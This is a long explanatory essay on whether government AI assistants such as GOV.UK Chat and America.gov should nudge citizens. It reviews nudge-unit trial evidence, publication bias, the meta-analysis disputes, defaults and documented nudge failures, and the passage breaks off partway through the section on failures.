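# Should government AI assistants be allowed to nudge citizens, given the evidence from nudge units?

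## What is a government nudge, and what changes when an AI assistant delivers it?

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts people's behaviour without removing any option or significantly changing the incentives. Governments have tested nudges on millions of people since about 2010, mostly by rewording letters, emails and text messages about tax, benefits and health. Several governments now run AI assistants that answer citizens' questions on those subjects. An agency that rewords a letter so that more people reply could reword its assistant's instructions for the same purpose, and policymakers have to decide whether to allow this.

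The standard definition comes from *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They call the setting in which people choose "choice architecture", which includes the layout of a form or the order of dishes in a canteen. They define a nudge as any feature of that setting that shifts people's behaviour predictably while leaving every option open and economic incentives largely unchanged. People must also be able to avoid it easily and cheaply.

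Suppose a British pensioner qualifies for Pension Credit, a means-tested payment that tops up low incomes for people over State Pension age, but has never claimed it. An agency that wants more people like this to claim could pursue that goal in several ways.

| Instrument | What the agency might do |
|---|---|
| Information | Publish the income limit and the number to call |
| Persuasion | Write to explain that the payment is a right and not charity |
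| Nudge | Move the phone number to the top of the letter, in large type |
| Incentive | Pay £50 to anyone who claims before June |
| Order | Require every pensioner to return an income form, on pain of a fine |

Incentives and orders are easy to tell from nudges because they change what a person gains or loses by each choice. Information is harder to distinguish from nudging, since any fact has to be placed and worded somehow, and both choices affect how many readers act on it. Persuasion works by argument or appeal, and a reader can weigh an argument and reject it, whereas large type gives no reason at all. But persuasion and nudging overlap: the line "most people who qualify already claim" is a fact, a reason of sorts, and a social cue of the kind government teams have used in letters for years. Critics often call nudging manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or subverts a person's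 capacity to decide. Philosophers dispute what counts as manipulation, but a letter with an invented deadline would qualify under nearly any definition.

### Nudge units and what they send

David Cameron's coalition government set up the Behavioural Insights Team inside the UK Cabinet Office in 2010. The team left the civil service in 2014 to become a company, which the charity Nesta later bought outright. In the United States, the White House formed a Social and Behavioral Sciences Team in 2014, and the General Services Administration opened the Office of Evaluation Sciences a year later. Many other national and local governments copied the model, and all of these teams came to be called "nudge units".

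Nudge units usually make small changes to messages that agencies already send. In a reminder about overdue tax, for example, a unit might add that most people in the area have paid, or put the payment link first. It sends the old version to a randomly chosen group of recipients and compares how many people in each group pay. The message is short and goes out once or a few times. An official reads the wording beforehand, and everyone in a group gets the same version. A conversation with an AI system may have none of these features.

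### The assistants now in use

A state assistant is a conversational AI system that a public agency offers to citizens under its own authority. Britain's general-purpose one, GOV.UK Chat, was added to the GOV.UK phone app without publicity in March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. According to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the launch post from the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, people ask questions in everyday language and get replies drawn from official guidance, with links to the source. The assistant "does not attempt to provide advice". By the official launch, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and demand was strongest for answers about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

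The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, reported that the GSA operates the site, that a White House team called the National Design Studio built it, and that it runs on the Grok and Gemini models. It opens with a chat box and some suggested questions, needs no account, and declines some political questions and some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (The News International, 2026) reported that its subjects include benefits, eligibility rules, fees and deadlines, but that at launch it could explain applications, not submit them. According to the site, it will offer forms, applications and renewals in one place by early 2027. Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*,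 reported that the president signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it.

In August 2026, Singapore's government began beta testing a chatbot intended to make official information more accessible (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). The agencies responsible said it does not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public.

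A British pilot on employment goes further than any of these. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology selected Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help build it, as announced on 27 January 2026 (TechForge, 2026). The system is "agentic", meaning it can carry out steps of a task as well as answer questions. It is meant to give job seekers personal career advice, guide them through government processes, send them to the right service and keep track of earlier conversations. Users will be able to control what it remembers and opt out at any time. In November, the Cabinet Office announced a separate project to build tools for 16 to 24-year-olds and their advisers from January 2027 (*Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work*, 2026). Trained professionals will decide what support each person gets.

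Smaller countries were early to launch government AI assistants. Greece opened its mAigov assistant in 2023. *Public services*, an undated overview by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that mAigov had since answered more than 1.6 million queries.

The launch post for GOV.UK Chat, Anthropic's announcement and Scribner's account of America.gov present these systems as ways to find information, get tasks done and find work, not as tools for changing behaviour. The published purpose of Singapore's chatbot is access to information. The employment pilot comes closest to a behavioural aim, since an agency could easily judge it by how many users take a job or a course. TechForge described a shift from answering questions to "guiding outcomes", but that phrase is a trade reporter's, not the government's. Launch publicity shows what governments have announced,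 but it doesn't show every choice their engineers have made. It leaves out the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model and that users normally do not see.

### How an assistant can nudge

Suppose the pensioner asks a state assistant for help with a heating bill, and mentions living alone on the State Pension. One reply might start with Pension Credit and then cover fuel discounts, another might mention Pension Credit only in the last line, and a third might cover only fuel discounts, since the question was about heating. All three can be accurate, but they will probably lead to different numbers of claims. Order and omission can influence people in any list, but a spoken or typed reply is short, and the person who asked doesn't see what it leaves out.

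Scribner's test of America.gov provides a small real example. The site suggested the question "How can I invest in my child's future?" Its reply began with a disclaimer that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed some methods families typically use, including Trump Accounts, the federal savings accounts for children. Nothing in the exchange shows an intention to promote the accounts. But the government's site supplied both the question and the mention of a government scheme, and a parent who arrived with no thought of saving may leave with a specific product in mind.

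Framing is the choice of words used to describe a single option, and it leaves the person's options unchanged. The assistant could describe Pension Credit as "a means-tested benefit", as "a top-up for people in your position" or as "£40 a week that you may be missing". The first wording may put off a pensioner who dislikes the idea of benefits, and the last presents the same payment as a loss.

An assistant can also follow up on a nudge. A planning prompt is a question that gets a person to decide when and how to act, such as "Which day will you ring?" or "Do you have your bank statements to hand?" A letter can include the question, but the person has no one to answer. An assistant that keeps a record of earlier conversations, as the employment pilot is meant to, could store the answer "Tuesday morning", send a reminder on Tuesday, and ask on Wednesday how the call went. Governments already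 use software to send personal reminders. According to the OECD, Singapore's "Moments of Life" app sends them for vaccinations and school enrolment.

An assistant that completes forms can also set defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. A mild default would be to fill in the Pension Credit form from government records and leave a box ticked that asks for the payment to be backdated. A stronger one would be to submit the claim on Friday unless the pensioner objects. Some of the capabilities this requires exist or are planned. America.gov promises applications by early 2027, and SoyaCincau's *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026) reports that Malaysia's MyGOV AI Chat can already retrieve a user's personal government records. It also reports that the chatbot makes mistakes, and an error in a pre-filled box goes through unless somebody notices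 it.

An AI assistant, unlike a letter, can answer objections. If the pensioner replies that benefits are for people worse off, the assistant can respond to that. If the pensioner then worries that having some savings rules out a claim, it can explain the rule, and it can keep answering objections until the pensioner agrees or gives up. It can address this person's particular worry, whereas a leaflet has room for only three or four common ones. This is persuasion more than nudging in the 2008 sense, and in one way it is more respectful than large type, because it gives reasons. But somebody has to decide whether the system should drop the subject at the first refusal or keep going, and which reasons it should lead with for which people. The term "AI-delivered nudge" therefore covers any nudge that a state assistant makes through its wording, ordering, prompts, defaults or arguments.

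Some evidence suggests that people do not simply discount advice from a machine. The OECD's companion overview, *Behavioural science*, reports that Ontario's securities regulator found no clear preference between purely human and purely AI financial advice, and that people were most likely to follow a human adviser who used AI.

Officials approve the text of a letter, but with an assistant they approve instructions, and the text differs for each person. In practice, this is the change that matters most for oversight. The instruction "encourage eligible people to claim" might produce one mild sentence for a pensioner who asks a narrow question and twenty minutes of argument for one who is lonely and likes to talk.

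### Why some influence is unavoidable

An agency can't completely switch all of this off and have the assistant give plain facts, as the engineering of GOV.UK Chat shows. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a system that searches GOV.UK for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Before the search, engineers filter the content to favour authoritative and current pages. After the search, the system re-ranks the results using a weighting scheme that staff drew up after reviewing every type of document on the site. A router sorts each question by type and picks a way of responding, so requests for advice are handled differently from requests for facts. The system prompt restricts answers to official guidance in the GOV.UK house style. When the guidance does not fully cover a question, the user gets a partial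 answer that points to the nearest material.

Each of these steps can affect our pensioner. If the weights rank a page about fuel discounts far enough above the page about Pension Credit, the model never receives the Pension Credit page and cannot mention it. The system may handle "Who can claim?" and "Should I claim?" differently. Listing every scheme alphabetically would still favour those near the top, because people tire of long lists. Refusing to answer would also affect the pensioner, who would probably go another year without the money.

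Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge does not mention intention, so some of these engineering choices are already nudges if they predictably affect claims. An agency can still avoid steering users deliberately. The Government Digital Service judged its versions of GOV.UK Chat on whether answers stuck to the retrieved guidance, addressed the question, were accurate, complete and consistent, and avoided embarrassing the government. None of these six criteria measures what users do afterwards. If an agency added "share of users who go on to claim" as a seventh and tuned the wording to raise it, the agency would be using its assistant to nudge deliberately, perhaps with no change that users could see.

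### The statistics behind the evidence

To learn whether a nudge works, an agency needs to know what people would have done without it. A randomised trial can show this by assigning people at random to different versions of a message, with a control group that gets the usual message or none. The groups should then be alike in age, income and everything else, apart from small random differences, so researchers can attribute a larger gap in claims to the message. AI simulations are not yet a substitute for trials. The OECD describes a project in the United Arab Emirates in which artificial survey respondents identified the most effective behavioural messages but often overestimated the messages' impact.

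If 17% of pensioners in the control group claim and 18.4% of those who got a reworded message do, the difference is 1.4 percentage points (pp). A press release could also call it an 8% increase, because 1.4 is about 8% of 17. Both figures are correct, but the percentage-point figure gives the number of extra claims, which is 14 for every 1,000 people.

To compare studies that measure different outcomes, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If willingness to claim averages 50 on a 100-point scale in one group and 55 in the other, with a standard deviation of 25, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The rise from 17% to 18.4% gives a d of about 0.04, but across a million pensioners it would mean 14,000 more claims.

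Two groups will always differ a little by chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a nudge with no effect would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than 5% of trials. A significant result is not necessarily important, because with a million people in each group, even a difference of 0.2 percentage points would be significant.

Small trials have the opposite problem. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. To have that chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 18.4%, a trial needs about 11,700 people in each group. With 1,000 in each, its power falls to roughly 13%, so about seven in eight such trials would miss a nudge that works. The rest would overstate its effect, because a difference in a trial of that size is statistically significant only if it is at least about 3.3 percentage points,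 more than twice the true effect.

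## How much do government nudges change behaviour, and why do published studies report more?

Across 126 trials by two American nudge units, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.3% to 18.7%. In 26 comparable papers from academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points on a base of 26%. Both figures come from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which is still the best evidence on what an ordinary government nudge achieves. DellaVigna and Linos had the result of every trial the units had run, written up or not, which reviewers of research almost never get.

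### The full record of two nudge units

The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with American federal agencies, and the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office worked mostly with cities. Between 2015 and July 2019 they ran 165 trials on almost 37 million people. Only 13% of those trials had appeared in a working paper or a journal.

To make the government and academic samples comparable, DellaVigna and Linos kept only randomised trials that had a clear control group, offered no money and measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person paid a bill. They excluded nudges that changed a default, which removed only two from the government sample. They applied the same rules to the trials in two earlier reviews of published research.

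| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| People | 505,337 | about 23.5 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average gain | 8.7 pp | 1.4 pp |
| Median gain | 4.1 pp | 0.5 pp |

In one of the government trials, the Office of Evaluation Sciences rewrote an email asking members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a retirement savings plan. The new version was simpler and more personal, listed the steps to take, and described what the reader stood to lose by not acting. Most of the 241 nudges were of this type, such as a clearer letter, a reminder, or a sentence about what other people do.

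The average gain was 1.4 points, but half of the government nudges gained 0.5 points or less, and only a quarter gained more than 1.4. The model that fitted the results well split the trials into two groups. The average gain was about 0.35 points in the larger group, which held 78% of the trials, and about 5 points in the other. An agency planning a single new message should probably expect a gain of half a point, though a gain of about five is possible.

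Results also differed by subject and medium. Nudges about fines and debts gained 2.4 points on average, those about benefits 0.9, those about health 0.7 and those about work and education 0.5. Government assistants now answer questions on all these subjects, and the British employment pilot will operate in the area with the smallest gain. Letters gained 2.4 points and emails 1.1. Changes to websites, probably the closest of these media to a chat window, gained nothing, although only four trials tested them. These are raw averages over different tasks and people, so the subject or medium may not have caused the differences.

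In about 61% of cases the control group got no message from the trial, so the measured gain includes the effect of hearing from the government at all. That effect seems smaller than one might expect, because the average gain was still 1.3 points where the control group got an ordinary message.

### How selective publication inflates an effect

With 484 people in each group and a base rate of 26%, a measured gain is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 5.5 points. Suppose the true gain is 1.4 points, as in the nudge units, and researchers run 1,000 trials of this size. Even if nobody cheats, about 72 of the trials will show a significant gain by luck. The average gain measured in those 72 will be 6.8 points, nearly five times the true gain, and even the smallest will be about four times the true gain.

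If journals published all 1,000 trials, the lucky and unlucky results would cancel out and the average published gain would be 1.4 points. Suppose instead that all 72 successes are published, but only one in ten of the other 928 trials. The published literature would then contain the 72 successes and about 93 other trials, with an average gain of 3.5 points.

Selective publication distorts the results of larger trials much less. With 10,000 people in each group and the same base, the threshold drops to about 1.2 points. Around 610 of the 1,000 trials cross it, and these average 1.8 points. Publishing only one in ten of the rest would raise the published average to about 1.7, an error few policymakers would notice. DellaVigna and Linos ran a fuller simulation, in which nudges also differ in strength. It suggests that if the nudge units' trials had been as small as the academic ones and published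 as selectively, their average gain would have been 3.4 points instead of 1.4.

They estimate that a trial with no significant result is one-tenth as likely to be written up and published as a trial with at least one. They took the strongest result from each of the 26 papers. It fell just above the usual threshold for significance in nine papers and just below it in only two. Researchers often test several versions of a nudge at once, and a single success seems to be enough for a paper. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 26 papers, and the true figure could be as high as one-third. The estimate covers both results that authors never submit and results that editors reject.

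Another sign of selection is that gains were larger in the smaller academic trials. Results should vary more among small trials than among large ones, but the average should be the same unless disappointing results are missing. In the nudge units' complete record, gains were not reliably larger in small trials.

Correcting for selective publication cuts the academic average from 8.7 points to 3.9, which closes about two-thirds of the gap with the nudge units. The share is 77% in a version of the model that also allows for differences between the nudges, and the published article concludes that it is about 70%. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the working paper that preceded the article, put the corrected academic average at 3.2 points and concluded that selective publication, made worse by small samples, could account for the whole gap. The data barely changed between the two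 versions (the working paper counted 243 nudges and a base of 17.2%), so the answer depends a good deal on the model. The two-thirds estimate also has a standard error of 26 percentage points. Selective publication is very likely the largest cause of the gap, but the estimates of its exact share are unreliable.

### What else separates the two samples

Academics tested different kinds of nudges from those the nudge units tested. They delivered 28% of their nudges in person, compared with less than 1% for the nudge units, and these in-person nudges had an average effect of almost 15 percentage points. Academics also had more control over their designs. DellaVigna and Linos asked the people behind the trials to rate, from 1 to 5, how close the final design came to the one they had wanted. The academics averaged 4 and the nudge units' leaders 3. Nudge units usually have to accept a city's demands,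 such as putting its name at the top of a letter and a paragraph from its lawyers at the bottom.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025) offers two further explanations, based on an analysis of 123 nudge trials on over 20 million people and two new trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. Nudges had less effect on people with little initial motivation than on those who were moderately motivated. They also appeared less effective when researchers measured the outcome broadly. If a text message sends people to one pharmacy for a vaccine they would otherwise have had at another, that pharmacy's bookings rise but the total number of vaccinations does not. Government mailings tend to reach unmotivated people along with everyone else. People who consult a state assistant already have a question, so they may be easier to influence than the recipients of a mass letter, though the paper did not test this.

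Some of the gap was error. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) examined the largest effects in the academic sample in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on Data Colada, a blog where three behavioural scientists check published research. The three largest effects came from one study in a Swedish supermarket. In one version, telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands apparently raised the organic share of sales from 25% to 76%. But the researchers had used the previous week's sales as the control instead of assigning a control group at random. The fourth-largest effect came from a researcher whom Cornell University had found guilty of misconduct, including falsifying data. The seventh was the effect of a nudge in school canteens plus a professional chef, mistaken for the effect of the nudge alone.

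After seeing a draft of the post, DellaVigna and Linos checked the 37 largest effects in their academic sample, found one more doubtful study and lowered the average effect from 8.7 percentage points to 6.4. By that estimate, faulty studies accounted for nearly a third of the original gap between the academic studies and the nudge units, and they may explain part of the gap attributed to selective publication in the model. The revised average is still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

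The 2020 working paper reports a survey in which 237 people, including academics and nudge-unit staff, guessed the results from a description of the two samples. The median academic expected 7 points in the journals, close to the actual 8.7, and 4 in the nudge units, almost three times the actual effect. The median practitioner expected 1.95 points in the nudge units. Practitioners guessed 3.3 points for the journals, which is far below 8.7 but close to the 3.9 that remains after correction, so people who ran government trials seem to have discounted the literature by about the right amount. These expectations affect research, because someone who expects a gain of 7 points will think a sample of 484 people is enough.

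### The dispute over the average nudge

A larger review, *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. If 17% of people act without a nudge, an effect of that size would lead roughly 15 more people in every hundred to act. In July 2022, the journal that published the study printed three letters disputing it.

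Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with many correction models, giving most weight to those that best predicted the results, and found a corrected average effect of d = 0.04. Some of these models, called selection models, estimate how much less often statistically insignificant findings are published. Others measure how reported effects grow as studies get smaller, and use that pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a single selection model and estimated an average effect of about zero. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, observed that the distribution of effects looked cut off at its lower end, as it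 would if many unsuccessful trials were missing.

Mertens and colleagues had considered this possibility in their original paper. Their sensitivity test gave an average effect size as low as 0.08 if publication bias was severe. They defended the higher figure, arguing that the data only partly supported severe bias, and did most of their analysis without correcting for it.

The title of the letter by Maier and colleagues claims more than its results support. They report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the average nudge, "no effect" and "some effect" predicted the data about equally well, so the evidence did not favour either. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average effect rose to 0.11 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. The evidence against an effect was much stronger for nudges that only supply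 or reword information, where the corrected average was 0.00.

An effect of 0.04 is also less damning than it sounds, because the nudge units' 1.4 points convert to a d of about the same size. "No evidence for nudging", from the heavily corrected academic literature, and "a highly significant 1.4 points", from the uncorrected government record, therefore describe similar effects in practice. The match may be partly luck, since the nudges differ and the conversion is crude.

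The bloggers at Data Colada rejected both sides' averages. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) looked up the extreme results in two of the categories that Mertens and colleagues used. The largest "food" effect, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta after it served bigger portions. The smallest came from an online survey about an imaginary restaurant menu. The largest "reminder" effect came from a trial with 46 teenagers, which compared bedtime text messages with no messages. The meta-analysis included the significant result for the 20 white participants, but not the insignificant results for the whole group and for the other participants. They argue that officials can't use an average of studies like these to predict what a particular reminder will do. The corrected averages are no more useful. Taken literally, the corrected result for finance means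 that every financial nudge has exactly no effect, including a default that puts drivers on one type of car insurance.

This objection is persuasive for anyone choosing a nudge, but it is weaker against the nudge units' 1.4-point average, because those trials mostly tested reworded letters and emails and measured a similar type of outcome. Since the trials were fairly similar and no failures were left out, their average is a reasonable first guess at the effect of the next such nudge.

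In September 2026 the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack raised a different problem in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*. Positive effects make up 91% of those Mertens and colleagues collected. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If a model centres that curve near zero, it implies that almost as many nudges backfire as succeed, and that researchers left nearly all the backfires unpublished. But the same data would arise if most nudges did very little, some did a lot and few did harm. Using a method that considers only positive results, Schimmack estimated their average effect at d = 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.60. An agency can't assume that average for a new nudge, because it doesn't know before running a trial whether the result will be positive.

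The nudge units' record can help settle this because it has no missing results. Fewer than a quarter of the measured effects were below zero. DellaVigna and Linos found that a single bell curve fitted the effects badly, and that a large group of tiny effects with a smaller group of big ones fitted far better. Schimmack's picture, in which most nudges hardly work, therefore looks closer to the truth than one in which nudges backfire half the time.

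P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until something is statistically significant. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) uses the same data and estimates that p-hacking offset about half of the bias from selective publication in the nudge literature, although most people would expect it to inflate the average further. One possible explanation is that researchers push modest estimates just over the significance threshold and get them published, when otherwise only estimates that were large by chance would have appeared.

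### What the newer reviews add

By 2025, researchers had combined 14 meta-analyses of nudging, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on emotion and self-regulation, reports that the average effect in this synthesis was d = 0.27. Averaging over several models of publication bias gave 0.29, but correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects gave 0.004. So whether there is any average effect depends on which of these two standard corrections is used. The researchers cautioned that such corrections can go too far, and concluded that nudges work modestly and unevenly.

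*Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) concludes from the same synthesis that nobody can yet distinguish effective nudges from statistical artefacts. This is a fair judgement of the published literature, because most of the underlying reviews were of low or critically low quality and the synthesis found no technique or setting that reliably predicted success. But it is too pessimistic about individual trials. When a nudge produces a gain of five percentage points in a trial with 10,000 people in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation.

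In a separate synthesis, whose abstract appears in New Economics Papers (2025), Kaiser, Kloidt, Mata and Hertwig estimated an average effect of 0.063 after correction. The interval, from 0.044 to 0.08, excludes zero. The variation between effects was about twice the average, so here too the average is a poor predictor of any one nudge's effect.

Reviews of narrower subjects have mostly reached similar results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covered 89 studies of health messages that describe what other people do or approve of. It found a small benefit that disappeared after correction, with moderate evidence that there was no effect. This matters for government assistants because they could easily add a line like "most people who qualify already claim" to a reply. In the nudge units' trials, messages with social cues produced gains of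 0.9 points, less than any other type.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of efforts to get citizens to behave in more environmentally friendly ways. In the abstract of their working paper, in New Economics Papers (2025), they describe published estimates in this field as highly variable and prone to selective reporting. In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, the corrected averages for households and for individuals were essentially zero. Nudges were one of the few categories that still showed some evidence of an effect, though it was considerably smaller than in the original studies.

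### Defaults are a separate case

None of these averages is a good guide to the effects of defaults, which an assistant that fills in forms will set constantly. In the supplement to *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) count a change as a default only if it alters what happens to someone who does nothing. Booking someone a flu-jab appointment doesn't qualify, because a person who does nothing stays unvaccinated. Nor does filling in a student-aid form from tax records, which they class as simplification.

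By this definition, an assistant that fills in the pensioner's Pension Credit form from government records has made claiming easier but has not made it the default, because the pensioner still has to send the form. An assistant that submits the claim on Friday unless the pensioner objects has made claiming the default. The ticked box asking for backdated payment is somewhere in between, because the pensioner does not have to act on that question but does have to send the form.

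True defaults appear to be stronger than messages. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.68, well above the 0.43 for nudges in general. Effects varied widely, and defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation. A box that a government assistant has already ticked may well look like official advice.

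The estimate comes from the same kind of published literature as the other large averages, so it deserves the same suspicion. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, Maier and colleagues found a corrected average of 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The 2025 synthesis described in *Emotion Beyond Bias* found average effects of 0.40 for structure nudges and 0.23 for information nudges, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The nudge units provide almost no evidence on defaults because they hardly ever changed one. Their nearest equivalent was "choice design", which includes asking people to make an active choice or making one option more prominent. It produced an average gain of 7 points across 12 trials, the most of any type.

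Defaults can also be weak. Uri and colleagues describe an experiment in which economists travelling to a conference could pay a fee to offset their carbon emissions. The share who paid was 39% when they had to opt in and 44% when they had to opt out. People who understand a choice and have a view on it can untick a box, but a pensioner who is unsure what "backdated" means is more likely to leave the box as it is.

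Workplace pensions are the best-known success for defaults, but newer long-run evidence is less impressive. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American retirement plans and found that automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income in the long run, while automatic increases in contributions added about 0.3%. Many employees left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, many withdrew their savings when they left, and many opted out of the increases, none of which would show up in a count of new members in the first year.

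How much a default's early effect shrinks probably depends on what the person has to do afterwards. *Emotion Beyond Bias* predicts that nudges work better for choices that persist once made than for behaviour that people must repeat, such as taking medicine or exercising. If this untested prediction is right, a default that submits a benefit claim should keep more of its effect than one that books the first of twelve training sessions.

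### What 1.4 points is worth

A gain of 1.4 percentage points can be good value, because an agency that is already sending a letter pays almost nothing extra to send a better one. Suppose it spends £100,000 on designing and testing new wording for a letter to a million pensioners who qualify for Pension Credit but do not claim it. At 1.4 points, 14,000 more people claim, at a cost of about £7 each. At the median gain of 0.5 points, 5,000 more claim, at £20 each. If each successful claim is worth £40 a week, the 14,000 new claimants receive about £29 million a year in total.

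Each extra claim costs more if the agency has to send a new letter. At £1 each for printing and postage, a million letters cost £1 million, so each extra claim costs about £79 at the average gain and £220 at the median, including the design work. That may still be worthwhile, but at that price a phone call or a home visit becomes a serious alternative. In DellaVigna and Linos's analysis of the government trials, cheap nudges, which used email or a message the agency was sending anyway, had about the same average gain as the trials overall.

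They regard 1.4 points as a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do, and they give three reasons: nudge units work under tight constraints and rarely get to change defaults, an agency that tests several versions can adopt the best, and later designs can build on earlier successes. The second reason needs some caution. When similar messages are tested against each other, the best result is usually due partly to luck, so the gain will tend to shrink when everyone receives that message.

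For a state assistant, the extra cost is lower still, because it is already writing a reply and a change to its instructions applies to every conversation. The value of the nudge then depends on the number of conversations. GOV.UK Chat had about 7,800 users by its official launch. Even if all of them had been eligible for an unclaimed benefit, a gain of 1.4 percentage points would have meant only about 110 more claims.

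## When have government nudges failed or made things worse?

The nudge units' average gain of 1.4 percentage points combines some large successes with many nudges that did almost nothing and a few that did harm. A nudge backfires if it does the opposite of what its designers wanted, or has a side effect that outweighs the benefit. Researchers have documented at least six kinds of failure, and governments ran only some of the nudges involved.

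| What went wrong | Case | Who ran it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Death counts on Texas road signs | State government | Natural experiment |
| Wrong message | A photograph on a web page about organ donation | UK government | Trial with 1.1 million people |
| Discouraging comparison | Feedback on household electricity use | Researchers | Field study |
| No effect at scale | Reminders about student aid | Researchers, in a national and a state campaign | Two randomised trials |
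| Annoyance | Fundraising reminders | Researchers and a charity | Two field experiments |
| Weaker support for stronger policy | A green-energy default | Researchers | Six survey experiments |

### Nudges that pushed people the wrong way

From August 2012, the Texas Department of Transportation used electronic highway signs to tell drivers how many people had died on the state's roads that year. Supporters of such messages hoped the number would shock people into driving more carefully. The economists Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen found that the messages led to more crashes.

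Texas ran its campaign of showing the count of road deaths on highway signs for only one week a month, before a meeting of its transportation commission, which created a natural experiment. In *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (*Science*, 2022), Hall and Madsen compared crashes on the highway after each sign in campaign weeks with crashes there at the same hour and on the same weekday in the rest of the month. They found that crashes over the ten kilometres after a sign rose by 1.35% in campaign weeks. Not every sign carried the count in those weeks. After adjusting for that, they estimated that displaying it raised crashes by 4.5%, about as much as raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour.

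The weeks weren't chosen at random, so they might have been more dangerous anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Hall and Madsen (2020) tested for this and found no meaningful increase in crashes on the road leading up to the signs, or in the equivalent weeks before the campaign began. However, crashes rose by 2.0% across the whole state, more than they rose near the signs, so something else about those weeks may have contributed.

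The details point to distraction. The increase in crashes was larger when the number of deaths displayed was higher, and it was largest in January, because Texas did not reset the count until February. It was concentrated on busy and complicated stretches of road. Crashes between vehicles increased but single-vehicle crashes did not, as one would expect if distracted drivers were drifting out of their lanes. When the count was low or the road was simple, the message seemed to help, so its effect could depend on what else the driver had to attend to. Hall and Madsen roughly estimated that the messages caused 2,600 extra crashes and 16 extra deaths a year in Texas.

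The British case involved a much smaller harm, but the evidence comes from a trial. In June and July 2013, people who had just renewed their vehicle tax or registered for a driving licence on GOV.UK saw a page asking them to join the NHS Organ Donor Register. The site showed eight versions of the page in rotation to 1,085,322 visitors (Sallis, Harper and Sanders, 2018, *Effect of persuasive messages on National Health Service Organ Donor Registrations*). With thousands of visitors a day, this rotation comes close to random assignment.

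When a web page simply asked visitors to register as organ donors, 2.3% did. Adding the sentence "Every day thousands of people who see this page decide to register" raised that to 2.8%. With the same sentence and a photograph of smiling people, only 2.1% registered, fewer than with the plain request. Registration was highest, at 3.1%, when the page asked visitors whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one and then asked them to help others.

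About 200 fewer people signed up when shown the photograph than when shown the plain request. That difference alone could be luck, because the team compared seven messages with the control and this result was only moderately significant. But the photograph also reduced the number of people who clicked to start joining, by far too much to be explained by chance. Visitors who did click were more likely than usual to finish the form, so the photograph must have put people off at first glance. Sallis and colleagues suggest that it made the page look like marketing and led visitors to think they had already finished what they came to do. The designers had good reason to expect the photograph to help, since photographs had done so in earlier work on charitable giving.

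Telling people what others do can also discourage the behavior it is meant to encourage. The organ-donor team avoided telling visitors that only a third of the population had registered, because earlier research had found that describing a good deed as something only a minority do can make people less likely to do it. People who already do better than average may make less effort once they know it. Hall and Madsen cite a 2018 study by Byrne and colleagues in which some households used more electricity after seeing how they compared with their peers.

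A tax or benefits letter could fail in the same way. If an agency warns our pensioner that a third of eligible people never claim Pension Credit, the pensioner may conclude that not claiming is normal. This is an inference from studies of other behaviour, so it is less certain than the findings on road signs and photographs.

### Nudges that stopped working or did damage elsewhere

American students who want federal help with college costs have to complete a long form, the Free Application for Federal Student Aid. Local programmes that encouraged students to apply had succeeded, so *Nudging at scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) tested their methods in two randomised trials that reached over 800,000 students, and found no effect on how many received aid. Trials this large would very probably have detected a gain of even one percentage point.

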